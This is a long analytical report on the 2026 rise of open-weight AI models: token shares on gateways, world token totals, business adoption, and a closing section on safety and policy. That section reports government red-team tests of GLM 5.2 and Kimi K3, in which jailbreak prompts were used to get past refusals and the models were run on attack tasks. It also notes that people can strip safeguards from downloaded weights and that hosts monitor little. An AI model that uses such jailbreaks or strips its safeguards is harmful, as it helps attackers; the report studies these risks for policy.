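Easy switching let customers respond within weeks to a new DeepSeek or Moonshot model, but they still needed a model worth switching to. It also doesn't favour open-weight models in particular. In July, a quarter of Vercel's larger teams ended up paying at least 20% more per token. Switching was also easy in December 2025, when open-weight models had less than a tenth of the gateway's tokens.

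Tunguz finds that open-weight token use on OpenRouter jumps with each group of launches and then stays at the higher level. If developers had only been trying out new releases, use would have dropped back after each launch.

Switching with one line of code doesn't guarantee the same results. SaaStr describes a test in which OpenRouter ran one open-weight model on several cloud services. The model's scores varied between services, sometimes a lot, as did how often it used tools, so a careful team has to test the host as well as the model.

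The type of customer matters too. In July, open-weight models had 36% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but only 7.3% on the one that Databricks runs for large companies, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). Both groups could buy the same models at similar prices, but large companies may have slower approval procedures, or more work that they trust only to the best models.

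### Diverted work and new work

Open-weight models can gain tokens by taking over existing work or by doing work that nobody gave to a model before. Personal assistants are the clearest example of existing work moving, since Google's share of their tokens more than halved in July as DeepSeek's grew. If the tokens used by personal assistants grew at the same rate as the whole gateway, Google's total in this category fell by at least a fifth, which means customers moved work away from it.

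This diversion was small compared with the growth of open-weight models. For every 100 tokens the gateway processed in June, Google handled 7 fewer in July and open-weight models handled 28 more. Even if open-weight models had picked up every token Google lost, that would account for only a quarter of their growth. Anthropic and OpenAI processed more tokens in July than in June.

But totals can hide work that moved from one model to another. Suppose one team moves its coding agent from Claude to Kimi K3, and another team starts a new agent on Claude that uses as many tokens. Anthropic's total stays the same, so K3's growth looks like new work even though it came from Claude.

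Vercel's description of K3's traffic as new therefore holds only in comparison with the older Kimi models. To find out whether K3 took work from other labs, Vercel would need to check whether individual teams that started using K3 cut back on Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. It has the records to do this, and the result would be far better evidence than monthly totals of whether open-weight models are replacing closed ones.

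Some new work may exist only because tokens became cheap. OpenRouter's customers paid for 52 times as many tokens in late November as in early January but spent only 8.4 times as much. An agent that reads every file in a project several times might be too expensive to run on a premium model but affordable on V4 Flash. Its tokens would not have been taken from a competitor, because nobody would have run it without the cheap model. If much of the growth came from such work, open-weight models could have gained most of the tokens while taking little business from closed labs.

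### Privacy, control and customisation

The Open Source Initiative lists several other reasons for choosing open models, including privacy, security, and the ability to inspect and modify them. It gives no figures for how much use each accounts for.

Customisation is the reason with the best evidence. Constellation Research reports that Fireworks, an American host, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, and that Fireworks says over 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. If so, those models process about 270 trillion tokens a week, more than everything OpenRouter processed in a week of late November. These customers want a model they can change, but they let a host run it. Fireworks sells customisation, so its customers aren't typical. They may also want to save money, since a small model trained for one job can replace a larger, more expensive one.

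Customisation probably explains less of the growth on gateways, where most requests go to standard models that any customer can use.

Privacy is a more complicated reason. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models. Mozilla also says closed labs still lead in security certifications and the deletion of customers' data, because they include both by default. Customers who use a hosted open-weight model still send their text to another company, but they can choose a host they trust, such as an American one for K3.

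The survey also helps explain why so much of this use is hosted. About a quarter of developers complained about maintenance, and nearly as many said open models were hard to deploy and scale. Developers who had given up on open models cited operational problems more often than those who still used them, but the two groups hardly differed on cost or compliance. A host takes over most of that operational work.

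Open weights also protect customers from losing a model. Teams that relied on Fable 5 could not use it during its suspension in June, whereas other hosts still offered V4 Flash after DeepSeek retired it. This protection may reassure a company choosing a model to build on, but few gateway customers seem to make much use of it, given how quickly they replace their models.

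## Had other services already passed one half?

Yes. On OpenRouter, the larger gateway, open-weight models passed half of all tokens between mid-March and mid-June 2026, probably around the beginning of May. On Vercel's gateway, they did not reach half until August.

### OpenRouter at the end of 2025

In December 2025, OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens. The study found that open-weight models had grown to about a third of OpenRouter's tokens. It classified each model separately, so OpenAI's GPT-OSS counted as open even though GPT-5 was closed.

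Use of open-weight models jumped when releases such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came out, and it stayed higher after the first weeks. But the researchers thought the share had levelled off, writing that "the equilibrium is currently reached at roughly 30%". They described a lasting division of labour in which closed models kept the most demanding work. That equilibrium lasted only a few months for tokens, though it has held up much better for spending.

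### OpenRouter's share a year later

OpenRouter's 2026 report puts the open-weight share at 31% in the week of 1 December 2025, 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% in the week of 23 November.

The share may not have fallen from a third to 31%, because the two reports seem to count tokens differently. When announcing *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) wrote that OpenRouter had just processed over a trillion tokens on every day of one week, or more than 7 trillion in total. The 2026 report gives only 5.4 trillion for the following week.

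A single model accounts for much of the recent open-weight share. According to OpenRouter's rankings, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, 28% less than the week before. It must have processed about 108 trillion in late November, more than 40% of OpenRouter's 250 trillion. Open-weight models processed about 61% of the remaining tokens. But if that model's customers had used closed models instead, the open-weight share would have been about 35%, not far above where it started.

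Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter but 22% to 27% of tokens, so the average closed-model token is roughly 8 to 10 times as expensive as the average open-weight one. The ratio on Vercel's gateway in August was 7.8.

### When did the share pass one half?

Two outside analyses of OpenRouter's public data narrow down the date. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) adds up the daily tokens of ten large labs and finds a 60-40 split in favour of closed labs in March and in favour of open ones by mid-June. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026) gives open-weight models a 69.1% share in the latest week of data. The article is dated 2 June, but Tunguz last changed it on 31 August, so the figure may be more recent.

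| Period | Open-weight share | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 1 December 2025 | 31% | all tokens | OpenRouter |
| March 2026 | 40% | ten labs | Dirac |
| Around 2 June, or later | 69.1% | named models only | Tunguz |
| Mid-June | 60% | ten labs | Dirac |
| Week of 9 November | 73% | all tokens | OpenRouter |
| Week of 23 November | 78% | all tokens | OpenRouter |

Dirac classifies each lab as open or closed, rather than each model. It counts GPT-OSS as closed because most of OpenAI's models are closed, and it counts a closed model from a mostly open lab as open. It also covers only ten labs.

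The missing labs probably don't change the result. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), a snapshot from mid-April, shows that the ten largest labs had about 89% of OpenRouter's tokens. If that was still true in June, open labs had at least 0.60 × 89% ≈ 53% of all OpenRouter tokens, even if every smaller lab offered only closed models.

Tunguz counts models, which is the better method, but covers only the popular ones that OpenRouter's rankings list by name, and this overstates the open-weight share. In early December, open-weight models had 88% of the tokens in OpenRouter's top ten (assuming that Tencent's Hy4 flash is open-weight, like Hy3), compared with 78% of all tokens two weeks earlier. If the gap was also 10 points in June, Tunguz's 69% would correspond to about 59% of all tokens, almost the same as Dirac's figure.

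A straight line between Dirac's two figures crosses 50% around the start of May. The real date could be several weeks earlier or later, because open-weight use tends to jump when new models come out. On Vercel's gateway, the open-weight share was only 11% to 13% in April and 29% in June.

### Why OpenRouter got there first

In the spring, customers of the two gateways used very different models. The table compares Vercel's figures for April with Codesota's for the four weeks to mid-April.

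| Share of tokens | Vercel | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 38% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 1% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai | 11% | at least 22% |
| Everyone else | about 2% | up to 42% |

Vercel counted only the four labs in the fifth row as open-weight, but that narrow definition can't explain the difference. The labs it left out had hardly any tokens on Vercel's gateway in April. On OpenRouter, three of them (Xiaomi, StepFun and Alibaba, which makes Qwen) together had 31% of tokens.

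The customers are a more likely explanation. A team with a finished product has to test a new model before releasing it to users, whereas the hobbyists on OpenRouter can try a cheap model the day it comes out and put up with a few bad answers. More than half of OpenRouter's use in 2025 came from outside the United States.

#### Free models

Companies sometimes make a model free to use for a few weeks to attract users, which can distort token shares. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro was free from 18 March to 2 April, so Dirac left it out for that period. Dataconomy reports that giveaways also raised the token count of MiniMax M2.5, the most-used model on OpenRouter in late February. Closed labs do this too. xAI offered a Grok coding model for free in 2025.

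Free use can't account for the majority in November, however. Excluding free tokens would bring the 78% share below one half only if free open-weight models processed more than 56% of all tokens on the gateway. The only free model in the top ten in early December, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, processed 4.6 trillion tokens in a week, less than 2% of the late-November total. Free models could have mattered more around the time the share passed one half, when the margin was small.

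#### Role-play

Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 52% of open-weight tokens in 2025 went to role-play, which includes interactive stories, games and adult chat. Programming came second with 15% to 20%. The researchers suggest that people choose open models for role-play because they often have weaker content filters and are easier to adapt. The categories are approximate because OpenRouter classified only about 0.25% of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each.

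The same study's figures can be used to estimate how much role-play raised the open-weight share. If open-weight models had a third of all tokens and 52% of those were role-play, open-weight role-play was about 17% of the gateway's tokens. Open-weight models handled 58% of role-play in late 2025, so all role-play would have been about 30% of the gateway's tokens. Outside role-play, the open-weight share would have been about 23% instead of 33%.

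By November 2026 role-play mattered much less, because agents were sending 79% of the tokens. Even if all the remaining tokens had been role-play on open-weight models, excluding them would leave open-weight models with a share of about 72%.

#### Size

OpenRouter processed 790 trillion tokens in October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). Vercel reports tens of trillions a month, so OpenRouter probably processes at least eight times as many.

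The combined open-weight share for the two gateways therefore depends mostly on OpenRouter, and it probably passed one half in June. At Dirac's mid-June rate of 6 trillion tokens a day, the ten labs would process 180 trillion in a month, including 108 trillion for open labs. If Vercel processed 60 trillion in June, which is probably generous, open-weight models' 29% share would be about 17 trillion. The combined share would then be 125 trillion out of 240 trillion, or 52%.

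By autumn both gateways had open-weight shares of over 70%, so Vercel's customers seem to have shifted toward open-weight models a few months after OpenRouter's. Anthropic dominates spending on Vercel's gateway but no longer always leads on OpenRouter. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's on 30 November.

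### Chinese models and open-weight models

In February, China's state-run international broadcaster, CGTN, had reported another "first" in *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026), with 5.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 2.7 trillion for American models. The figures come from one gateway, OpenRouter, but CGTN's headline, like TechCentral's, presents the result as global. The figures also compare countries, so they can't show when open-weight models overtook closed ones.

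Chinese models probably didn't have a majority of OpenRouter's tokens in February either. EconoTimes' figures imply that OpenRouter processed about 7 trillion tokens a week in January, and Codesota's imply about 19 trillion a week by early April. If growth was steady, the total would have been about 11 trillion a week in late February. Chinese models would then have had a little under half, and about 3 trillion tokens would be missing from the comparison, most likely because it covered only the most-used models.

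Codesota treats Chinese models and open-weight models as the same category. It reports that "Chinese open-weight labs" had 52% of tokens in the weeks to mid-April, but that figure includes all models from Chinese labs, whether or not their weights are public. It also leaves out Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models, which Codesota counts as Western. The period includes Xiaomi's free offer, and without Xiaomi the Chinese share would be 45%.

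Some Chinese models are closed. In the average week of the 2025 study, Chinese open-weight models had 13.0% of tokens, open-weight models from other countries had 13.7%, and closed models from other countries had about 70%, which leaves roughly 3% for closed Chinese models. Slightly more than half of open-weight tokens at the time therefore went to models from outside China, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral.

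The categories of open-weight models and Chinese models now overlap much more, so they are easier to confuse. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and Chinese labs had built seven of those. But American open-weight models are becoming somewhat more popular. Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked ninth in early December, and Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, processed 2.5 trillion tokens in its first week.

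### What August 2026 was a first for

The August majority was a first only for Vercel's gateway. Role-play and free trials probably make up less of the traffic there than on OpenRouter, so the majority still suggests that open-weight models had spread from early adopters to more cautious customers.

Google had led OpenRouter's weekly text requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August, and Mozilla calls August the first month in which an open model led on that measure. Requests are a useful check because one long agent request counts the same as one short question. DeepSeek's lead therefore can't come only from agents resending the same text, although agents also make many requests. A lab can lead without a majority, so this doesn't show that most requests went to open-weight models.

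## Do open-weight models process most AI tokens in the world?

Open-weight models probably don't process most of the world's AI tokens, at least as of mid-2026. Nobody counts all the world's tokens, but published totals suggest that Vercel and OpenRouter together process only about one in twenty. Closed models from ByteDance and Google process the largest known shares of the rest. The biggest unknown is China, where state media report a very large total without saying which models account for it.

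### How much do the gateway figures settle?

The world share is a weighted average of the share on gateways and the share everywhere else:

overall share = g × s + (1 − g) × r

Here g is the gateways' share of all tokens, s is the open-weight share on gateways, and r is the open-weight share everywhere else. In November s was about 75%. If g is 5%, open-weight tokens on gateways make up 0.05 × 0.75, or 3.75%, of all tokens. For the open-weight total to reach 50%, the remaining 46.25 percentage points must come from the other 95% of tokens, so r must be 46.25 ÷ 95, or about 48.7%.

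The required r barely depends on s. It would be 47.4% if every token on the gateways went to an open-weight model, and 52.6% if none did. Even the rise on Vercel's gateway from under 10% to over 70% lowers the share needed elsewhere by only about three points.

Gateway customers aren't a fair sample of everyone else, so gateway data is a poor guide to the world share. People who use ChatGPT or the Gemini app, for example, don't go through a gateway. Gateways also differ a lot from each other. In July, open-weight models processed 36% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and 7.3% on the one Databricks runs for large companies. With g at 5% and s at 75%, the world share would be about 38% if everyone else behaved like Vercel's July customers and 11% if they behaved like Databricks'.

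### What closed labs process themselves

Google publishes the most data on token use. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's programming interface (API), which developers use to send requests directly, handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, up 40% in three months. That is about 46 trillion a day, more than OpenRouter's 36 trillion in late November.

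Google also publishes a much larger figure, 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, or about 105 trillion a day. AllMind's *Google's latest AI numbers are huge* compares this with an earlier 480 trillion a month, which Google had described as the total "across our surfaces", meaning all its products. The 40% growth implies that direct requests from developers came to about 33 trillion tokens a day in July. They were presumably lower in May, so they were probably less than a third of that month's total. Google has open-weight models, the Gemma family, but its own products run mainly on the closed Gemini models.

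OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Panto, which collects statistics about the company, gives 15 billion a minute for 2026, or about 22 trillion a day. That figure is second-hand and leaves out ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users each sent three messages a day, and each message used 3,500 tokens, the average for a human request on OpenRouter, the app would add about 9 trillion tokens a day.

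That may be far too low. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) reports that in March, ByteDance's cloud arm became the third company in the world to pass 100 trillion tokens a day. Google was probably one of the first two, and OpenAI is the most obvious candidate for the other. If it was OpenAI, then ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products use several times as many tokens as its API.

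Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a total, but its revenue allows a rough guess. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. According to Ramp data reported by Fortune, Claude Fable 5 cost businesses roughly $10 per million tokens and made up 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic but 11.4% of the spending. Anthropic's tokens therefore cost about $5.30 per million on average, and at that price $90 million buys 17 trillion tokens. But heavy users of cached input pay much less per token, and subscribers to Anthropic's apps may too. At $1 per million, the same revenue would mean 90 trillion tokens a day.

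Microsoft's figures are older. On its July 2025 earnings call, the company said that Foundry, its platform for developers, had processed over 500 trillion tokens in the year to June, or about 1.4 trillion a day. Tunguz (2025), in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, quotes an earlier statement that Foundry processed over 100 trillion tokens in one quarter, including 50 trillion in the final month. That month's rate was about 1.7 trillion a day. Tunguz mistakenly writes 1.7 trillion a month and concludes that Google processed 574 times as much as Foundry, when the correct ratio is about 20. Such mistakes are easy to make because companies report tokens per minute, day, month or quarter.

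### What is in China's total?

China's National Data Administration reports that the country used 21.1 quadrillion tokens in 2025. According to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026), daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of the year, and passed 140 trillion in March 2026.

TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives a much higher figure of more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June. *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), a short item from the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经), says that in mid-November state television was still reporting the same number as the latest data.

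Much of this use is of Doubao, ByteDance's family of closed models. TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) reports that Doubao processed 120 trillion tokens a day in March. By June it had passed 180 trillion, according to *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报).

These figures are hard to reconcile. In March, Doubao accounted for 120 trillion of China's 140 trillion tokens, which left 20 trillion for all other models. In June, it accounted for 180 trillion of 500 trillion, which left 320 trillion. Token use by the other models would therefore have grown 16-fold in three months, while Doubao's grew by half.

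Some of that growth is surely real. Use of DeepSeek's V4 models grew quickly in the same months, and TechNode reports that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 received 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had. But most of the jump more likely comes from a change in what the total covers. Xinhua, the state news agency, was still using the 140 trillion figure in early August, more than a month after the date of the 500 trillion figure, in *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026).

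China has enough computing power to process 500 trillion tokens a day. Xinhua puts the country's AI computing capacity at the end of June at 2,185 exaflops, or about 1.9 × 10²⁶ calculations a day. Processing 500 trillion tokens would take about 7% of that capacity on a model the size of DeepSeek's V4 Flash and 55% on one the size of Kimi K3, assuming two calculations per token for each parameter in use. Chips rarely get close to their rated speed, so the 500 trillion figure is believable only if small models processed most of the tokens, or if much of the input was cached and needed little computing.

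The official total covers much more than the services companies sell to developers. The Securities Times reports that models on China's public clouds processed 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, 9% of the official total. ByteDance had 49.5% of this market, or about 960 trillion tokens. By the end of the year, Doubao was processing around 60 trillion tokens a day, enough to reach 960 trillion in 16 days, so most of its tokens probably came from ByteDance's own apps. Tan Dai, the head of ByteDance's cloud arm, attributed Doubao's growth in early 2026 mainly to AI video creation and agents, according to TechNode.

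Apart from Doubao, the mix of open-weight and closed models is unclear, because none of the official totals separates the two. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi have released the weights of their main models, while Alibaba releases the weights of some Qwen models and keeps others closed.

### Why nobody counts private use

Companies that host open-weight models publish some totals. In August, Fireworks processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day and Together AI more than 400 trillion a month, or about 13 trillion a day. Constellation Research reports that nine months earlier Together's traffic was about 30 billion a month, but Tunguz had already reported 2 trillion a day in September 2025. The 30 billion figure is probably a misprint or covers only one of Together's products.

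A hosting company has to count tokens to bill for them. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers pays for hardware and electricity rather than tokens. Its software may keep a count, but the hospital has no reason to publish it. The model's developer can't see the use either, because the weights don't send usage data back.

Download counts are a poor substitute for token counts. Xinhua quotes a Chinese official as saying that Chinese open-source models have more than 10 billion downloads worldwide. That's more than one for every person on Earth, so a large share must be automatic, such as servers fetching the same file each time they start. Download counts can also understate use, as when a company downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand machines.

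The average number of tokens processed per download could fall anywhere in a wide range. If each download led to an average of 1,000 tokens a day, 10 billion downloads would mean 10 trillion tokens a day, less than Together processes. At 100,000 tokens per download, the total would be 1,000 trillion a day, more than all the published totals combined. Downloads can show which models developers are trying and whether interest is rising, but not how many tokens the models process.

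The number of modified versions is slightly better evidence than the number of downloads. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. Constellation Research argues that building on a model shows more commitment than downloading it. That seems right, but most of these versions may get very little use, while a few could each process more tokens than all the rest combined.

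In August, the information company Thomson Reuters announced an in-house model, based on Qwen, for reviewing documents, a job it had previously given to Claude. The model probably processes a lot of tokens. If it runs on the company's own servers, those tokens no longer count toward Anthropic's total and don't appear in anyone else's.

Private use may well be smaller than hosted use, because a busy host can usually run the same model more cheaply. No count exists to test this inference from costs.

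### The published totals side by side

| Who | Date | Trillion tokens a day | What the figure covers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | June 2026 | over 500 | national total, rules unclear | both kinds |
| Doubao | June 2026 | over 180 | text, images and video | closed |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 105 | its own products and customers' requests | almost all closed |
| Google, API | October 2026 | 46 | developers' requests | almost all closed |
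| OpenAI, API | 2026 | 22 | developers' requests, without ChatGPT | almost all closed |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | 17–90 | estimate from revenue | closed |
| Microsoft Foundry | year to June 2025 | 1.4 | developers' requests | both kinds |
| Fireworks | August 2026 | over 40 | hosted models | mostly open-weight |
| Together AI | August 2026 | over 13 | hosted models | mostly open-weight |
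| OpenRouter | late November 2026 | 36 | gateway requests | 78% open-weight |
| Vercel | 2026 | about 1–3 | gateway requests | over 70% open-weight by autumn |

Adding up this column would count many tokens twice. China's total includes Doubao, and Google's total for all products includes its API. When a customer uses Gemini through OpenRouter, both OpenRouter and Google count the tokens. The same happens when a gateway sends a request to Fireworks.

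The companies also count different things. Google's largest figure includes the work its models do inside its own products, much of which no customer requested or paid for. Doubao's figure includes images and video, which each company converts into tokens in its own way. A short video can use far more tokens than a long conversation, so a popular video tool can raise a company's total even if the number of people using its models barely changes.

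Cached input can make an even bigger difference. The average agent request on OpenRouter has 86,200 tokens. If 90% of its input is cached, a company that leaves out cached tokens would report about 9,400, a ninth as many. Few of these companies explain which method they use.

China has no common rules either. On 20 November, the head of the National Data Administration said the agency would improve the standards for metering and billing tokens, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景 健全词元计量计费、质量测评等标准规范* (2026).

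The dates of the data also matter because use is growing so fast. Nearly half of the tokens OpenRouter processed in the year to November came in the last eight full weeks.

### What range is plausible?

A rough estimate for mid-2026 is still possible if the overlaps are removed. The next table uses 50 trillion tokens for Anthropic, near the middle of its range, and adds 9 trillion for ChatGPT to OpenAI's total. The gateways' row uses their much smaller June volumes.

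| Trillion tokens a day | Closed | Open-weight | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 180 | – | – |
| Rest of China | – | – | 320 |
| Google | 105 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 50 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 31 | – | – |
| Fireworks and Together AI | – | 53 | – |
| OpenRouter and Vercel | 4 | 4 | – |
| Total | 370 | 57 | 320 |

The open-weight share was 57 ÷ 747, or about 8%, if all the unknown Chinese tokens went to closed models, and about 50.5% if they all went to open-weight models. An even split gives 29%. Open-weight models therefore had a majority only if they processed nearly every Chinese token outside Doubao.

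Changing the weakest assumptions moves the upper limit by a few points. Varying Anthropic's total from 17 to 90 trillion tokens puts it between 48% and 53%. If OpenAI was the other company above 100 trillion, the limit drops to about 46%. If half of Doubao's tokens were video, leaving them out would raise the limit to about 57%, though splitting the rest of China's tokens evenly between open and closed models would still give only 33%.

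The range is much narrower if the 500 trillion figure is wrong. China's daily use grew by 40% between December and March. Another 40% by June would have brought it to about 200 trillion tokens, including 180 trillion from Doubao. The unknown part would then be only 20 trillion, and the world's open-weight share would be between 13% and 17%.

Private use could raise all these figures. If the unknown Chinese tokens were split evenly between open-weight and closed models, open-weight models on private hardware would have needed to process another 313 trillion tokens a day to reach half, about six times as many as Fireworks and Together combined. That's a lot for private hardware, and some of this use may already be in China's total. The table also leaves out Microsoft, xAI and other companies whose tokens come mostly or entirely from closed models.

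A share between 15% and 35% therefore looks most likely for mid-2026, and a majority looks unlikely but possible. Even 15% would be a large increase from September 2025, when Tunguz estimated that hosted open-source models had 1% to 3% of the market.

The share has probably risen since June. OpenRouter alone now sends about 28 trillion tokens a day to open-weight models, up from around 4 trillion in June. But Google's API traffic also grew by about 13 trillion tokens a day between July and October, nearly all of it from closed models. There are no newer totals for Doubao, Fireworks or Together, so nobody can extend the table to December with any confidence.

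The two gateways had about 5% of the total, or 8% if China's total was 200 trillion. Both shares are probably too high, because they compare the gateways' November volumes with June volumes for everyone else, and the others kept growing after June. Even at 8%, open-weight models would need nearly 48% of the tokens processed elsewhere to reach half of the total.

### How many firms pay for open-weight models?

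Counting businesses avoids most of the problems with counting tokens. In July, 6.1% of the businesses in Ramp's data that bought AI, up from 4.5% in January, paid for a model-serving platform, a service that gives access to open-source and Chinese models. Anthropic's share of businesses was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%.

The 6.1% could be too high or too low as a measure of open-weight use. Many of these platforms also sell closed models, so some of their customers may not use open-weight models. But Ramp can't identify a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers, and may miss one that pays for access through a larger Amazon or Microsoft bill.

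About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used an open-weight model in June, twice Ramp's figure. Vercel's customers build software and can switch models easily, so they are likely to adopt open-weight models sooner than the ordinary businesses that use Ramp.

Neither figure rules out open-weight models processing a large share of tokens. In Ramp's data, at least seven times as many businesses paid Anthropic (43.5%) as paid for a serving platform (6.1%). But in August, the average closed-model token on Vercel's gateway cost 7.8 times as much as the average open-weight one. If both groups spent the same amount per firm, and the platform customers bought only open-weight models at that discount, the platform customers would get slightly more tokens in total than Anthropic's customers.

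Tunguz, who invests in start-ups, writes that more of these companies now choose small, customised or open-source models by default. Tunguz gives no numbers, and young software companies are among the first to try cheaper options. But an established product can switch too: Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, used to customise closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and has now trained its own model on top of Kimi K3.

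Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found in August that the growth of open-source models had not yet reduced what businesses spent on OpenAI or Anthropic. Businesses buying AI for the first time were still choosing the established American labs.

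## What does the shift change for safety, security and government policy?

When developers move from closed to open-weight models, the job of stopping misuse passes from a few labs to dozens of hosts, and it is unclear how many hosts do it. The shift also makes Western companies more dependent on Chinese labs. Governments have done little to slow it so far. The United States considered banning Chinese open-weight models in summer 2026 but backed off.

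### Who can monitor, block or withdraw a model?

The developer of a closed model can check requests for misuse, block customers and take the model offline. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a campaign against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. With open weights, these powers depend on where the model runs:

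| Where the model runs | Who can check requests | Who can block a customer | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, developer's service | developer | developer | developer |
| Open-weight model, lab's own servers | lab | lab | lab, but only from its own service |
| Open-weight model, another host | host | host, but other hosts may accept the customer | nobody; a host can only stop offering it |
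| Open-weight model, private hardware | owner of the hardware | nobody outside | nobody |

When DeepSeek retired V4 Flash, other hosts kept selling it, and they could have done so even if the model had turned out to be dangerous. People who download the weights can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

All the tokens that Vercel and OpenRouter count are in the first three rows of the table. Each request passes through a gateway and a host, and either could check the request or refuse the customer. But refusing a customer achieves less when the model is open-weight, because dozens of other hosts may offer the same model.

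### What do hosts actually do?

The large cloud companies publish little about how they test open-weight models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Amazon and Google may test Chinese models without announcing it. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves safety testing to the customer.

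Even less is public about whether hosts look for misuse once a model is in service. Gateways' privacy promises make misuse harder to detect. Because Vercel keeps no prompts or answers, it could check each request as it passes but couldn't search past requests for a pattern, such as an attack split into hundreds of harmless-looking steps. Many customers have good reasons to want their data deleted, and a closed lab that promises to keep nothing has the same problem.

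According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the White House considered an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted to avoid regulation blocked the order.

### How do the models do in safety tests?

The most detailed public tests come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers. They measured its safeguards in three ways:

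- They sent 30 requests for help with hacking that had a clearly malicious purpose. GLM 5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.
- They gave it 10 long tasks that involved building an attack on a known software flaw. It never refused.
- They asked sensitive questions about biology. It answered more often than the American models and in more detail.

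GLM 5.2 refuses requests that sound criminal but fulfills similar ones that don't mention a crime. Some of those requests are legitimate, since security teams build attacks to test their own systems.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, but GLM 5.2 had only the safeguards trained into its weights, so the comparison isn't quite equal. CAISI warns that hosted versions may give different results, and Z.ai's own service might do better. But CAISI's setup is realistic for a customer whose host adds no filters.

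In July, the British and American government testing bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM 5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The second test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

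The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so real networks should be harder to attack. But the testers switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards never stopped it from trying. A criminal choosing between the public versions would therefore find a smaller gap than these scores suggest. Cost wouldn't be much of an obstacle, because even an attempt that used the maximum of 100 million tokens would cost about $72 on K3, assuming the same mix of cached input, new input and output as the average agent request.

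Z.ai's next model, GLM 5.3, raised more concern. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, notes that the weights are now public. Z.ai can verify users on its own service but not people who run downloaded copies, so the restriction covers those copies only if Z.ai removed those abilities from the weights.

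OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after the launch that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because K3 did poorly at the most serious attacks. However, K3's results may not hold for GLM 5.3, which is a newer model.

### Hijacked agents

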